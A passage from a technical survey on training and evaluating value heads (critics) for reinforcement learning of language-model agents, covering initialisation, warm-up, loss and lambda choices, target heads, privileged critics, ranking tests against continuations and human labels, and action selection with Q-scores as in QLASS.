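The three parts are the variances of the true values across situations, of the critic's errors, and of the outcomes around the true values. After the first click in the shoe shop, the true values have a variance of 0.06. If the critic's errors have a larger variance than this (a standard deviation above about 0.25), the critic produces noisier advantages than subtracting the average return from every attempt.

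To test whether a bad critic harms the agent, Pan and colleagues added noise to the outputs of a converged critic in FrozenLake, a multi-turn grid game with random movement. The agent did worse as the noise grew, and training collapsed at a standard deviation of 10, which is far larger than the game's typical state values of about 0.5. The experiment shows that critic noise alone can ruin training, but not that the harm starts exactly at zero. In Sokoban, the critic's explained variance stayed low for about 150 steps, while the agent's gradients were unusually large and its success rate was low and erratic.

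### Initialising the head

A linear head with random weights of standard deviation $\sigma$ starts with predictions of standard deviation $\sigma\lVert h\rVert$, where $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of the hidden state vector. If the vector has 2,048 entries of typical size 1, its length is about 45. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the initial predictions are then about ±0.45, as large as the value of the results page.

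Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, compared initial weights on a 35-billion-parameter model with a hidden size $H$ of 2,048. The tasks were single-turn reasoning problems with a reward of −1 or +1:

| Standard deviation of the initial weights | Loss, first 20 steps | Loss, last 20 steps | Gradient norm, first 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 17.5 |
| $1/(H+1)$, about 0.0005 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 4.3 |
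| 0 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 5.8 |

The loss is half the squared error, so predicting 0 everywhere would give a loss of 0.5. The head with the largest weights started with a higher loss than that. The two smaller settings gave nearly the same results, so keeping the weights small matters more than their exact scale.

The head's bias can be set to a sensible first guess. *Darwin Mobile Agent* reports that starting with zero weights and a bias of 0.1 worked about as well as training the critic first. Such a head initially predicts 0.1 for every page, so its explained variance starts at 0 instead of far below. In the shoe shop, the natural bias would be 0.45, the agent's success rate. The paper still recommends training the critic first in case the guess is wrong.

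### Warming up the critic

A warm-up trains the critic before the agent starts learning from it. T1 is a terminal agent with 122 billion parameters that can take more than 300 turns per task, and its critic is a separate model of the same size. Yang and colleagues first trained an actor and a critic together for one epoch on 14,601 terminal tasks, then kept only the critic. Those tasks support only a pass-or-fail reward, whereas the main run's reward is based on the number of tests passed, so they then recalibrated the critic over two rounds of rollouts.

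In the main run, which used a warm-up, explained variance never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. In an earlier run without a warm-up, it started at −33.6 and was negative for 30 of 58 logged steps. The two runs also used different tasks and rewards, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the warm-up.

When the head shares the agent's backbone, an untrained head can damage the agent directly as well as through bad advantages. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) studies this arrangement in an agent that decides when to use a search tool. Without a warm-up, a 7-billion-parameter agent scored about 9 points lower on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. Calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, was 0.238 without a warm-up, 0.137 after a warm-up on random data, and 0.043 after one on a chosen mixture. The mixture covered questions the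 model could and could not answer unaided, each attempted with and without the tool.

Shen and colleagues also found that the choice of data matters. Only 5.0% of their initial model's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% later in training. A critic trained only on the early responses can learn that long answers fail, and then penalise them just as the agent becomes able to write good ones. A shopping agent could have the same problem if its early successes were all short and the critic learned to penalise every click on "back".

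They therefore pooled attempts from models of different strengths. The critic trained on this pool had a higher explained variance early in training, and the agent finished with an average score of 80.8 instead of 79.9. The critic also learned from five times as many attempts, so the variety of the data may explain only part of the gain.

Warm-up length varies widely. FACTOR, the method in *How Much, Then Where*, uses 10 steps; *Le Critique* uses 20; and Pan and colleagues tried 200. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from warm-up on a set of 1,460 maths problems, though they used 15 warm-up iterations in their larger experiments.

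Held-out attempts are a better guide than a fixed number. *Limite 1B* (2026) tracks the loss, explained variance and AUC. AUC is the probability that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, a high AUC with low explained variance means the critic orders attempts well but its scores are on the wrong scale, and a short recalibration may be enough.

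### Learning rate and gradient clipping

A new head can dominate the critic's gradients even though it is tiny. For a prediction error $e$, the gradient for the head's weights is $e\,h$, while the gradient that enters the backbone is $e\,w$. With the numbers above, $h$ has length 45 and $w$ has length 0.02. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the head's 2,048 parameters accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm during the first ten updates of a 35-billion-parameter critic.

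This matters because gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a limit. If the head raises the norm to 14 and the limit is 1, the backbone's gradient also shrinks fourteenfold. Shen and colleagues raised the limit from 1 to 10, which cut the share of clipped updates from 99.7% to 12.5%. However, the final loss was 0.20 with either limit and with no clipping. Adam may explain this, because it divides each gradient by its recent typical size, which cancels most of a steady shrinkage. The higher limit is a reasonable precaution, but these results are not evidence that it improves the critic.

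The critic usually needs a higher learning rate than the actor because it must learn values from scratch and then adapt as the agent changes. Shen and colleagues use five times the actor's rate and make two passes over each batch. Qi and colleagues use ten times the actor's rate, and T1's main run uses fifteen times. If the actor and critic share a backbone, only the critic's head can have its own rate, because both losses update the same backbone weights.

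Yang and colleagues tested the ratio on their 27-billion-parameter agent. Raising it from 10 to 20 lifted explained variance from −39 to +0.11, and a faster critic reached its first positive value at step 30 instead of step 50. But the agent's reward stayed flat in all these runs. If nearly every attempt at a hard task scores zero, a better critic only predicts those zeros more accurately. The team concluded that the reward was the bottleneck, and for T1 they rewarded each passed test instead of only complete success.

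### Choosing the loss

For rewards of 0 or 1, the choice between squared error and cross-entropy seems to matter little. *TPPO* trained critics with each loss for a fixed actor on single-turn mathematics, and measured how often they correctly predicted whether the value rose or fell during a response. Accuracy was 50.5% with squared error and 50.7% with cross-entropy, both close to chance.

Limiting the output has clearer benefits. A linear head can predict 3 when the highest possible reward is 1. Qi and colleagues pass the head's output $z$ through a function that keeps the value between the lowest and highest reward:

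$$V=R_{\min}+(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right)$$

If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the return variance is 0.25, limiting the value head's output to between 0 and 1 keeps explained variance from falling below −3, which rules out a score like −39. In a small maths test, training was unstable with an unlimited head, while a limited one let the reward approach its maximum. The limits have to cover every possible return. In VETTA's version of ALFWorld, which gives 10 for success and −0.1 for each invalid action over up to 50 turns, they would be −5 and 10.

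T1 and S3AC also use value clipping, which limits how far an example can push a prediction during one round of updates. If the old prediction was 0.25, the return is 1 and the clipping range is 0.2, the example stops raising the prediction once the prediction passes 0.45. The range must suit the reward scale, since 0.2 would be a very tight limit for rewards of 10.

Some training set-ups discard attempts that run out of turns or tokens. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make the critic overestimate a task's value. For example, if four out of ten shopping attempts buy the right shoes and earn 1, while one buys the wrong shoes and five reach the turn limit, all earning 0, the task's value is 0.4. A critic trained only on the five finished attempts learns 0.8 instead. Those attempts also earn 0.8 on average, so their average advantage is zero and training doesn't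 encourage the agent to finish. With the correct value of 0.4, finishing has an average advantage of +0.4.

The same failure appeared when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on coding problems. The reward of finished attempts rose, while the share of unfinished ones approached 100%. Of the three options they tried, training the critic on every attempt and the actor only on finished ones worked best. *Darwin Mobile Agent* found that when an attempt reaches a limit, setting the future value to zero works better than using the critic's estimate.

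EasyPPO also adjusts for tasks with unequal noise. Even when the critic's prediction is exactly right, squared error produces a gradient whose average squared size grows with the variance of the returns, so noisy tasks can dominate an update. Zhou, Mang and colleagues divide each task's loss by the standard deviation of its returns, and set a minimum divisor so that tasks with identical returns do not get enormous weights. This should matter most for rewards such as T1's, where tasks have different numbers of tests.

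These changes, together with smaller critic batches, raised the best validation score above PPO's by 14.9% on coding, 2.3% on single-turn mathematics and 9.5% on multi-turn search. These are relative gains from one run per method on each task.

### Separate lambda settings for actor and critic

GAE can supply both the actor's advantages and the critic's targets, with a different $\lambda$ for each. An error in an advantage affects one update of the agent, but the critic learns an error in its target and can pass it on to its next target. Qi and colleagues therefore train the critic on observed outcomes ($\lambda=1$) and use a lower $\lambda$ for the actor. In their maths test, training was steadier this way than with $\lambda=0.99$ for both.

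A fixed $\lambda$ below 1 has the same drawback as token-level discounting: the outcome almost disappears from the early advantages of a long response, but not from those of a short one. Shen and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both set the actor's $\lambda$ according to the response length $L$:

$$\lambda_{\text{actor}}=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

With the S3AC setting of $\alpha=1.5$, the final residual has a weight of about 0.51 in the first token's advantage, regardless of response length. Applied to turns instead of tokens, the formula gives $\lambda=0.93$ for a ten-turn episode, close to the 0.95 that VETTA uses.

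Small differences near 1 can matter. *Le Critique* reports a side test on single-turn reasoning tasks in which 0.999888 gave clearly higher rewards than the paper's usual setting of 1. Over a response of 8,192 tokens, 0.999888 reduces the weight of the outcome to 40%. A search over only 0.9, 0.95 and 1 would miss 0.999888.

Qi and colleagues also stopped rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. When the agent solves nearly everything, the true advantages are close to zero, and rescaling turns the remaining noise into large updates. On their small dataset, removing this step improved performance on held-out problems, but on a larger one the gain was modest.

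### Target heads and double Q-learning

A critic that bootstraps at every step trains $Q(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma V(s')$, where $V(s')$ comes from the same network. In a language agent, the text of $s'$ contains all of $s$ and $a$, so an update that raises $Q(s,a)$ will often raise $V(s')$ as well. This raises the target, and the next update moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the higher value. In the logs, the average prediction rises while the agent's success rate does not change.

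The standard remedy is a target head, a slowly changing copy that supplies $V(s')$. *GoldenStart* (2026), which does not use language models, gives the usual update:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\theta+(1-\tau)\theta'$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the main weights, $\theta'$ the copy's weights and $\tau$ a small number. With $\tau=0.005$, the copy takes about 140 updates to move halfway to a new value. ArCHer, the turn-level method of Zhou and colleagues, updates delayed copies of its Q and V models in this way. Copying only the head is enough when the backbone is frozen, as in Digi-Q. If the backbone also changes, so do the hidden states fed to the copied head, and its predictions can change quickly even though its weights change slowly. A critic trained on observed outcomes needs no target head, because its targets contain no predictions.

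Double Q-learning solves a different problem, which arises when the target uses the highest Q-value among several actions. Suppose two clicks are both worth 0.50, and each estimate is too high or too low by 0.10 with equal probability. The higher of the two estimates is 0.60 in three cases out of four and 0.40 in the other, so it averages 0.55. Repeated over many turns, this overestimation accumulates. Double Q-learning chooses the action with one estimator and takes its value from another:

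$$y=r+\gamma\,Q_2\big(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q_1(s',a')\big)$$

If the two estimators' errors are independent, the average in this example returns to 0.50. ILQL instead takes the lower of two Q-values for the same action and so would underestimate the value, averaging 0.45 here.

A paper that claims to use double Q-learning may not implement it, so a reviewer should check that the formula uses two different sets of weights, one to choose the action and one to value it. *Cascaded LSTMs based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Goal-driven Dialogue* (2019) says that it uses double Q-learning, but its formula uses the target network for both steps. That is ordinary Q-learning with a target network, which leaves the overestimation in place. A critic that predicts only V doesn't need double Q-learning, because its target contains no maximum over actions.

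### Critics that see information hidden from the agent

The agent's critic is often needed only during training, so it can use information that the agent will never have. Such a critic is called privileged. In the shoe shop, its input could include which product satisfies the order. It would then only have to estimate whether the agent is likely to buy that product, without also having to determine whether A or B is right.

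To avoid biasing the agent's training, *Le Critique* requires the extra information to be independent of the agent's next choice, given the history so far. The correct product meets this condition because it was fixed before the attempt began. Other attempts at the same task, including their rewards, also meet it. Later pages from the same attempt do not, because they depend on that choice. POISE takes its baseline from another attempt for the same reason.

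The paper tested the idea with 4-billion-parameter models. The largest gain came in a multi-turn Sudoku task, where the agent fills in one cell per turn and the critic is given the solved grid. Without that grid, the critic has to solve much of the puzzle to estimate a move's value. On a single-turn programming task, the critic was given only the other three attempts and their rewards. It outperformed the group average used in GRPO, while an ordinary critic did slightly worse than that average.

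Qi and colleagues gave the critic the reference answer in single-turn mathematics, with mixed results. On about 40,000 problems, the agent learned faster and scored higher on a held-out competition. On 1,460 problems, it also improved faster, but its held-out score peaked and declined earlier, a sign of overfitting. When they gave a critic the grading rubric for open-ended writing tasks, the critic's explained variance rose but the agent did no better.

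*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found an even larger gap between the two measures. At the last token of a maths response, the privileged critic had an explained variance of 0.97, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary one, but the accuracy of the agents trained with them differed by at most 0.9 points at every batch size. The two critics were nearly identical near the start of a response, so most of the improvement came after the model had made its important choices, when better credit assignment could make little difference.

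A privileged critic also needs its own forward pass, because the agent's hidden states must not contain the answer. This removes the main compute saving of a head on the agent's network. Nor can a privileged critic choose actions after deployment, when the right answer is unknown.

### Switching the critic off

EVPO uses explained variance to decide, task by task, whether to trust the critic. At each training step, the agent makes several attempts at a task. If explained variance over those attempts is positive, the critic supplies the baseline. Otherwise the baseline is the attempts' average return, as in GRPO. The critic keeps learning in both cases. Pan and colleagues used 3-billion-parameter agents for the three multi-turn tasks and a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics:

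| Best validation success | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| WebShop | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| Mathematics, single-turn | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

Each figure is the best checkpoint's result on 32 tasks with 16 attempts each, so the five-point lead over PPO on WebShop is weak evidence. The gain on Sokoban is much larger, although another critic-based method, StarPO-S, reached 45.5% there. Pan and colleagues also tried switching at thresholds from −0.2 to 0.2, and zero worked best. Training with a higher threshold collapsed late, when the agent needed the critic's finer distinctions, while a lower threshold slowed early learning because the critic was still poorly trained.

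TETHER, the second method in *Le Critique*, mixes the two baselines instead of switching between them. It starts with the average return of the other attempts and gives the critic more weight as the critic's predictions improve. It sets that weight using only earlier batches, so an attempt's own reward cannot influence its baseline. EVPO lacks this safeguard because it chooses between the baselines using the returns of the same attempts.

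TETHER beat an ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, two of them multi-turn. On Sudoku, it did worse than using the group average alone, even though it eventually gave the critic more weight there than on any other task. *Le Critique* suggests that relying only on a poor critic early in training does damage that slows the rest of training. Both methods need several attempts per task, and both keep the critic in memory even when they are not using its predictions.

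## Testing whether the scores judge individual steps

Explained variance and AUC show how well a critic predicts the end of an attempt. A builder who wants to reward or choose single steps needs to test three things separately:

- whether attempts with higher scores succeed more often
- whether the scores are calibrated, so that about 70% of the situations scored near 0.7 end in success
- whether the estimator ranks different actions correctly when the agent could take any of them from the same situation

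An estimator can pass the first two tests and fail the third.

### A model that only recognises the task

Suppose an agent faces two equally common tasks and succeeds at one 90% of the time and at the other 10% of the time. A model identifies the task from the instruction and predicts 0.9 or 0.1 at every step, whatever the agent does. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 across the two tasks combined. The model's errors have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 within each task, so its explained variance is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64.

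The model also has an AUC of 0.90 and perfect calibration. But it gives every action in a situation the same score, so it ranks actions no better than chance. Its two tasks differ so much in difficulty that its explained variance still exceeds 0.24, the value for a perfect critic after the first click in the shoe shop.

The opposite failure is also possible. The true values of clicks A and B are 0.75 and 0.25. An estimator that scores them at 0.30 and 0.20 ranks them correctly and would choose the right product, but it understates the difference between them by a factor of five.

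### The same fault in trained critics

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, found something close to the two-task model in practice. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter model, took about 5,000 intermediate states from its solutions to about 1,000 maths problems, and estimated the value of each state from 20 fresh continuations. They then trained a PPO critic on the frozen model's attempts and measured its average absolute error:

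| Prediction for each intermediate state | Average error |
|---|---|
| Average reward of 40 attempts at the same problem | 0.164 |
| PPO critic, on data it had not seen | 0.161 |
| PPO critic, on data it had trained on | 0.152 |

The critic's predictions were nearly identical to the problem's average reward, so they offered little information about individual steps. Some of the error comes from the reference values, which are estimated from 20 continuations. Where the true success rate is 0.5, even a perfect estimator would differ from these values by about 0.09 on average. The similarity between the critic's error and the average reward's error is therefore more informative than the size of either.

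*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls a similar problem "value flattening". Values estimated from continuations often changed sharply between neighbouring reasoning steps, while the critic's predictions hardly changed. The same thing happened in FrozenLake, where the true values are known, and the problem was worse in larger mazes.

Some common checks cannot detect this. Shen and colleagues plotted their critic's first prediction for each prompt against the average return of independent attempts at that prompt, and the two rose together. This supports using the critic as a baseline for each prompt, but the two-task model would pass the same check.

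### How to run a ranking test

A better test compares several actions from one situation. *VinePPO* (2024) did this for mathematics by sampling five next steps from a shared state and checking whether the critic gave its highest score to the best one. For an agent, the procedure has six steps:

1. Hold out whole tasks. If the estimator has trained on other attempts at a test task, it may simply remember how hard the task is.
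2. Run the current agent on the held-out tasks and choose situations at random from the early, middle and late parts of its attempts.
3. Sample several responses in each situation and keep the distinct actions.
4. Restore the situation, take one of the actions, and let the same agent finish the task. Repeat this for each action and average the outcomes to get reference Q-values.
5. Score every action with the estimator. A head that predicts only V can score the page that follows each action.
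6. Check calibration across all the actions, and ranking only between actions from the same situation.

For calibration, the builder sorts the $N$ scored actions into bands, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar q_b-\bar y_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of actions in band $b$, $\bar q_b$ their average score and $\bar y_b$ their average outcome. If the actions in the band from 0.7 to 0.8 have an average score of 0.75 but only 60% of their continuations succeed, that band has a gap of 0.15. The outcome used here must be the same quantity the head was trained to predict. A head trained with discounting, or on rescaled values like those in QLASS, will look badly calibrated against plain success rates even if it has learned its target exactly.

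The simplest measure of ranking is the share of pairs of actions that the estimator orders in the same way as the reference values, with a tied score counting as half. Random guessing gives 50%. Another useful measure is the correlation between the scores and the reference values after subtracting each situation's average from both. The subtraction removes any credit for recognising the task.

### How many continuations are enough

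Reference values from a few continuations are so noisy that even a perfect estimator will often disagree with them. The table shows how often it would agree, excluding pairs of actions whose reference values tie. In each pair, the actions' true success rates lie on either side of 50%.

| True gap between two actions | Agreement, 3 continuations each | Agreement, 16 continuations each | Continuations each for the gap to equal two standard errors |
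|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 96% | Over 99% | 6 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 90% | 48 |
| 0.10 | 63% | 74% | About 200 |
| 0.05 | 57% | 63% | About 800 |

A builder can measure this limit by running a second, independent batch of continuations. If the two batches often rank the same pairs differently, a low ranking score is weak evidence of a poor estimator. Using the first batch to find pairs with large gaps and the second to label them is also sensible, because otherwise the test will favour pairs whose gaps look large by luck.

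Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, ran a test of this kind in ALFWorld. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter model partway through PPO training, and the critic valued the real situation that followed each candidate action. With three continuations per action, 195 pairs had different reference values:

| Pairs | Critic's order was correct |
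|---|---|
| All 195 | 57% |
| Lower half by gap between the critic's two values | 53% |
| Top quarter by gap between the critic's two values | 71% |
| One action succeeded three times, the other never | 11 of 12 |

The overall score of 57% is barely distinguishable from chance, since the standard error for 195 pairs is about 3.6 points. But a perfect critic would also score 57% if every true gap were 0.05, so the overall score alone doesn't show how good the critic is. The last two rows are better evidence that the critic's values carry some information about individual steps. Its values for the two actions in a pair typically differed by only 0.008, which suggests that it also understated the differences between actions.

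A second experiment confirmed that the critic's rankings were useful. Gao and colleagues sampled four actions at every step, tried each distinct one in a copy of the environment, and let the critic choose. The agent succeeded in 70.4% of games, compared with 56.9% when it took the most common of the four actions. When it took the most common action unless another would finish the task immediately, it succeeded in 59.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from judging intermediate steps. A critic that is right only slightly more often than chance on noisy pairs can still help, because it ranks the important pairs correctly and can repeat this many times in an episode.

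### The cost of the test

A test with 100 situations, three actions each and 16 continuations per action needs 4,800 continuations. If each continuation takes another eight steps, the agent takes 38,400 steps in total. At the 3 to 6 seconds per step that *ProAct* reports for a small model, the test would take 32 to 64 hours running one continuation at a time, or about an hour with 50 copies of the environment running at once.

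Oh and colleagues consider both human labels and repeated rollouts infeasible at scale for agents, but a test set is much smaller than a training set. The test still needs an environment that can return to the same situation. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trains models to write advice for agents. Its method has the same requirement, which the paper describes as expensive when trajectories are long and tool calls are costly. If the environment can only restart a task from the beginning, the builder can test the first action but not the later ones.

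### Human labels in AgentProcessBench

The scores can also be tested against human judgement instead of continuations. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides human labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories. Five models of different strengths produced the trajectories on 200 tasks from four benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that require several facts), GAIA (research with web tools), BFCL (calling software functions) and τ²-Bench (customer service conversations).

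Experts marked each step +1 if it was correct and moved the task forward, 0 if it was reasonable but had little effect, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. After an error, later steps that depended on it also got −1 until the agent corrected the mistake or moved to an unrelated part of the task. Two experts labelled every trajectory and agreed on 89.1% of steps. They could see suggestions from three language models, which might have influenced their labels. When a separate group labelled 100 trajectories without the suggestions, its labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps.

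Final outcomes are poor labels for individual steps. In failed BFCL attempts, 64.3% of steps were labeled correct, and in successful HotpotQA attempts, 14.0% were labeled incorrect. The share of correct steps is also a poor measure of an agent, because the weakest of the five agents often gave up early on hard tasks, before it could make many mistakes.

Fan and colleagues asked 20 language models to label the same steps. They measured step accuracy and how often a model correctly identified the first error, counting an attempt as correct if both the model and the experts found no error. The last two rows of the table are approximate baselines calculated from the published step counts:

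| Labeller | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with reasoning, the best overall | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, the best open model | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| The attempt's true outcome copied to every step (+1 or −1) | About 65% | |
| +1 for every step | About 63% | |

The best open model was only slightly more accurate than copying the outcome to every step, although the model wasn't told whether the attempt had succeeded. Eight of the 20 models scored below 63%, so a builder should always report these simple baselines alongside step accuracy. Models gave too many +1 labels and had the most trouble with neutral steps. For instance, it often becomes clear only later whether a search was useful.

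Step labels also helped in choosing between finished attempts. On GAIA, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 picked a correct answer from eight attempts 56.6% of the time when it judged only outcomes, and 64.2% of the time when it also used its step labels. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/53, which suggests that the test had 53 questions and that using step labels led to four more correct answers.

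Results on this benchmark do not transfer directly to a value head. The language models read the whole trajectory before labelling any step, whereas a value head has no access to later steps. The rule for dependent errors can also disagree with the advantage. If the shopping agent clicks on the wrong product and then picks the right colour, the rule gives both steps −1. The advantage of the second step could be zero or positive, because the agent chose well given the page it was on. First-error accuracy avoids most of this problem.

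### QVal and the values of a stronger agent

*QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues, 2026) tests step scores without training an agent on them. It uses a strong reference agent's Q-values for several actions in each situation, and measures whether a scoring method ranks the actions in the same order. Researchers can then compare methods that would otherwise need different training set-ups, and reuse the reference values for each new method.

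The first version covers 21 methods from seven families in four environments, with six open models and more than 1,200 experiments. The methods include scores based on model confidence, self-distillation and text-embedding similarity. Simple prompts that ask a model for a score consistently beat recent methods from the literature across model sizes and environments, so any trained Q head should have to beat a prompted score as a baseline.

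*SignalBench* describes what appears to be the same project under another name. Its ALFWorld data, *signalbench alfworld*, includes reference values for a task in which the agent has to put a pepper shaker in a drawer. Taking the shaker from a cabinet has a value of 0.857 (0.95³), and going to a drawer with it has a value of 0.903 (0.95²). These powers of 0.95, along with data fields that refer to a Monte Carlo maximum, suggest that the values measure how quickly the best of several runs finished the task. A reliable action and a risky one could therefore have the same value if their best runs finished equally quickly.

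This makes QVal a good screening test for general methods, but it cannot replace running continuations with the builder's own agent, because the best action for a strong agent may be a bad choice for a weaker one.

### CriticSearch: comparing three kinds of score with human labels

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CriticSearch*, compared several ways of scoring the turns of a search agent. They took 20 trajectories and asked 12 people to judge each action. They then measured how well three kinds of score agreed with the human labels:

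- Language models read the whole attempt and the correct answer, then marked each search as good or bad.
- Monte Carlo estimates averaged the outcomes of 10 new continuations after each action.
- The outcome reward gave every turn the final result of the attempt.

Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with the human labels about 80% of the time. Monte Carlo estimates agreed less often, at about the same rate as a 7-billion-parameter language model, and the outcome reward agreed least. When the model could not see the correct answer, its agreement fell moderately but stayed above the outcome reward's.

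The test is small, since the agents in *CriticSearch* search at most four times per question, so 20 trajectories contain at most 80 searches. Apart from noise, the Monte Carlo estimates may have scored low because they are Q-values, which depend partly on the difficulty of the question. A useless search on an easy question can have a higher Q-value than a useful search on a hard one, because the agent will probably answer the easy question correctly anyway. This is the two-task problem again, and comparing the human labels with advantages would have been fairer.

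The language models are also instructed to mark a repeated search as bad. A repeated search wastes a turn but may not change the chance of a right answer, so it would not lower a score based on continuations by much. Some disagreement between the two kinds of score is therefore expected even if both are accurate.

### What human labels and continuations measure

People usually judge whether a step makes sense given the task and what the agent knows, while continuations measure how often a particular agent succeeds after that step. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) points out that a critic has to infer from a situation both what counts as success and how the agent will behave from there. Human labels mostly reflect what counts as success.

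A human label and the advantage can disagree about a sensible step if the agent handles what follows badly. Suppose the shoe shop also offers a page of filters. A strong agent that opens it finds the right shoes 95% of the time, but the agent in the example often sets the wrong filter and succeeds only 30% of the time. A person would call opening the filters a sensible step, while its advantage for this agent is 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15. Both judgements are correct. The builder should use the advantage to choose this agent's next action, but the human label can be used to find a skill the agent could learn. If the agent learned to use the filters, the advantage would become positive.

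Hidden information causes a different kind of disagreement. In another ALFWorld example from *SignalBench*, an agent looking for a watch reasonably decides to search the drawers first, but the action has a value of only 0.158. One likely reason is that every continuation starts in the same room, and the watch in that room is not in the drawers. The same step might score well if averaged over many rooms. A test should therefore include many tasks, and a builder should not treat one low value as proof of a bad decision.

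### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| High explained variance, but ranking near 50% | The head recognises the task and ignores the action | Subtract each situation's average score before correlating with continuations |
| Scores hardly change during an attempt | Value flattening, or hidden states with little information about the action | Compare changes in score with changes in the success rate of continuations |
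| Good ranking, but poor calibration | Discounted or rescaled targets, or data from an older agent | Compare with the exact training target, then with fresh attempts |
| Good results only on familiar tasks | The head has memorised task difficulty | Split the data by task and test again |
| Ranking near 50%, and repeated tests disagree | Too few continuations | Compare two independent batches of continuations |
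| Nearly every step gets a positive label | The scorer favours positive labels | Compare with labelling every step +1 |
| Agreement with continuations, but not with people | The agent cannot follow up good steps, or people penalise harmless repetition | Repeat some continuations with a stronger agent |

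## Using the scores to pick actions and to train the agent

A Q head can improve an agent without changing the agent's weights. At each turn, the software samples several responses from the agent, scores each one with the head and executes the one with the highest score. A builder can also train the agent on the scores, so that it chooses better actions without needing the head at run time.

### Choosing among sampled actions

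On the results page of the shoe shop, the agent clicks A with probability 0.4. If the software samples $K$ clicks and Q ranks them correctly, the agent ends up on B's page only when all $K$ samples are clicks on B, which has probability $0.6^K$:

| Candidates | Chance that A is among them | Chance of the right purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 2 | 64% | 57% |
| 4 | 87% | 69% |
| 8 | 98% | 74% |

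Choosing at this page alone cannot raise success above 75%, the value of A's page. Choosing again at later turns can.

Extra candidates help only if they differ. Lin and colleagues found so little variety in their agent's WebShop actions that they had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the task description to increase it. Zainullina and colleagues found that a higher sampling temperature, which makes responses more random, helped when there were few candidates and mattered little when there were many.

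Sampling $K$ responses multiplies the text the agent writes by $K$. In a long episode, most of the computation goes into reading the history, so the total rises much less than $K$-fold. The software can sample the candidates in parallel, but it has to wait for the longest one and then for the scores.

All this assumes a Q head. With a critic that predicts only V, the agent has to try each candidate action in a copy of the environment, as in Gao and colleagues' ALFWorld test.

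### QLASS's results

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-2-7B agent on expert demonstrations, then used this procedure with two candidates per turn. Best-of-6 in the table is the attempt with the highest true reward out of six complete attempts by the same agent. ETO trains the agent on pairs of better and worse attempts and uses no critic at run time.

| Average reward × 100 | Fine-tuned agent | Best-of-6 | ETO | QLASS |
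|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.1 | 67.9 | 67.4 | 70.3 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 67.4 | 70.2 | 73.8 | 75.3 |
| ScienceWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 53.0 | 57.6 | 65.0 | 66.4 |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 60.0 | 62.1 | 68.6 | 77.9 |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar rooms | 67.2 | 69.4 | 72.4 | 82.8 |

In ALFWorld's unfamiliar rooms, QLASS solved 111 of 134 tasks, while the fine-tuned agent solved 90 and best-of-6 solved 93. Its lead over ETO is large in ALFWorld but only one to three points elsewhere. When Lin and colleagues cut the WebShop demonstrations from 1,938 to 1,000, the fine-tuned agent's score dropped to 21.7, while QLASS scored 67.3 and ETO 66.7.

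A reviewer should check whether the QLASS benchmark results depend on choosing among several finished attempts. The published algorithm runs $N$ complete guided attempts and returns the one with the highest final reward from the environment. A real shopping agent cannot do this, because it would have to make several purchases before learning which was right. The selection has no effect if $N$ is 1, but the paper gives that value only for generating training data and does not state $N$ for the benchmark results. Lin and colleagues call their evaluation "one-shot", which suggests a single attempt. But they also report giving all the run-time methods the same search budget, which would make $N$ equal to 3, because six plain attempts require about as many responses as three guided attempts with two candidates per turn.

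The best-of-6 results give a rough estimate of how much of QLASS's gain could come from selecting among attempts. In ALFWorld's unfamiliar rooms, picking the best of six unguided attempts by true reward added only three tasks, so most of QLASS's 21 extra tasks probably came from choosing better steps. Selection may help guided attempts more, though, if they vary more than unguided ones. On WebShop, the same selection added 4.8 points to the unguided agent, two-thirds of QLASS's 7.2-point gain, so the WebShop result needs a rerun with $N=1$ before anyone relies on it.

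### Scores learned from preferences

In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025) train the scorer on comparisons between actions instead of target numbers. For each task, they first build a tree of attempts using Monte Carlo tree search, which directs new attempts towards steps with high average rewards or few visits. Then, at each step of the best attempt, they pair the action taken with the lowest-valued alternative from the same situation.

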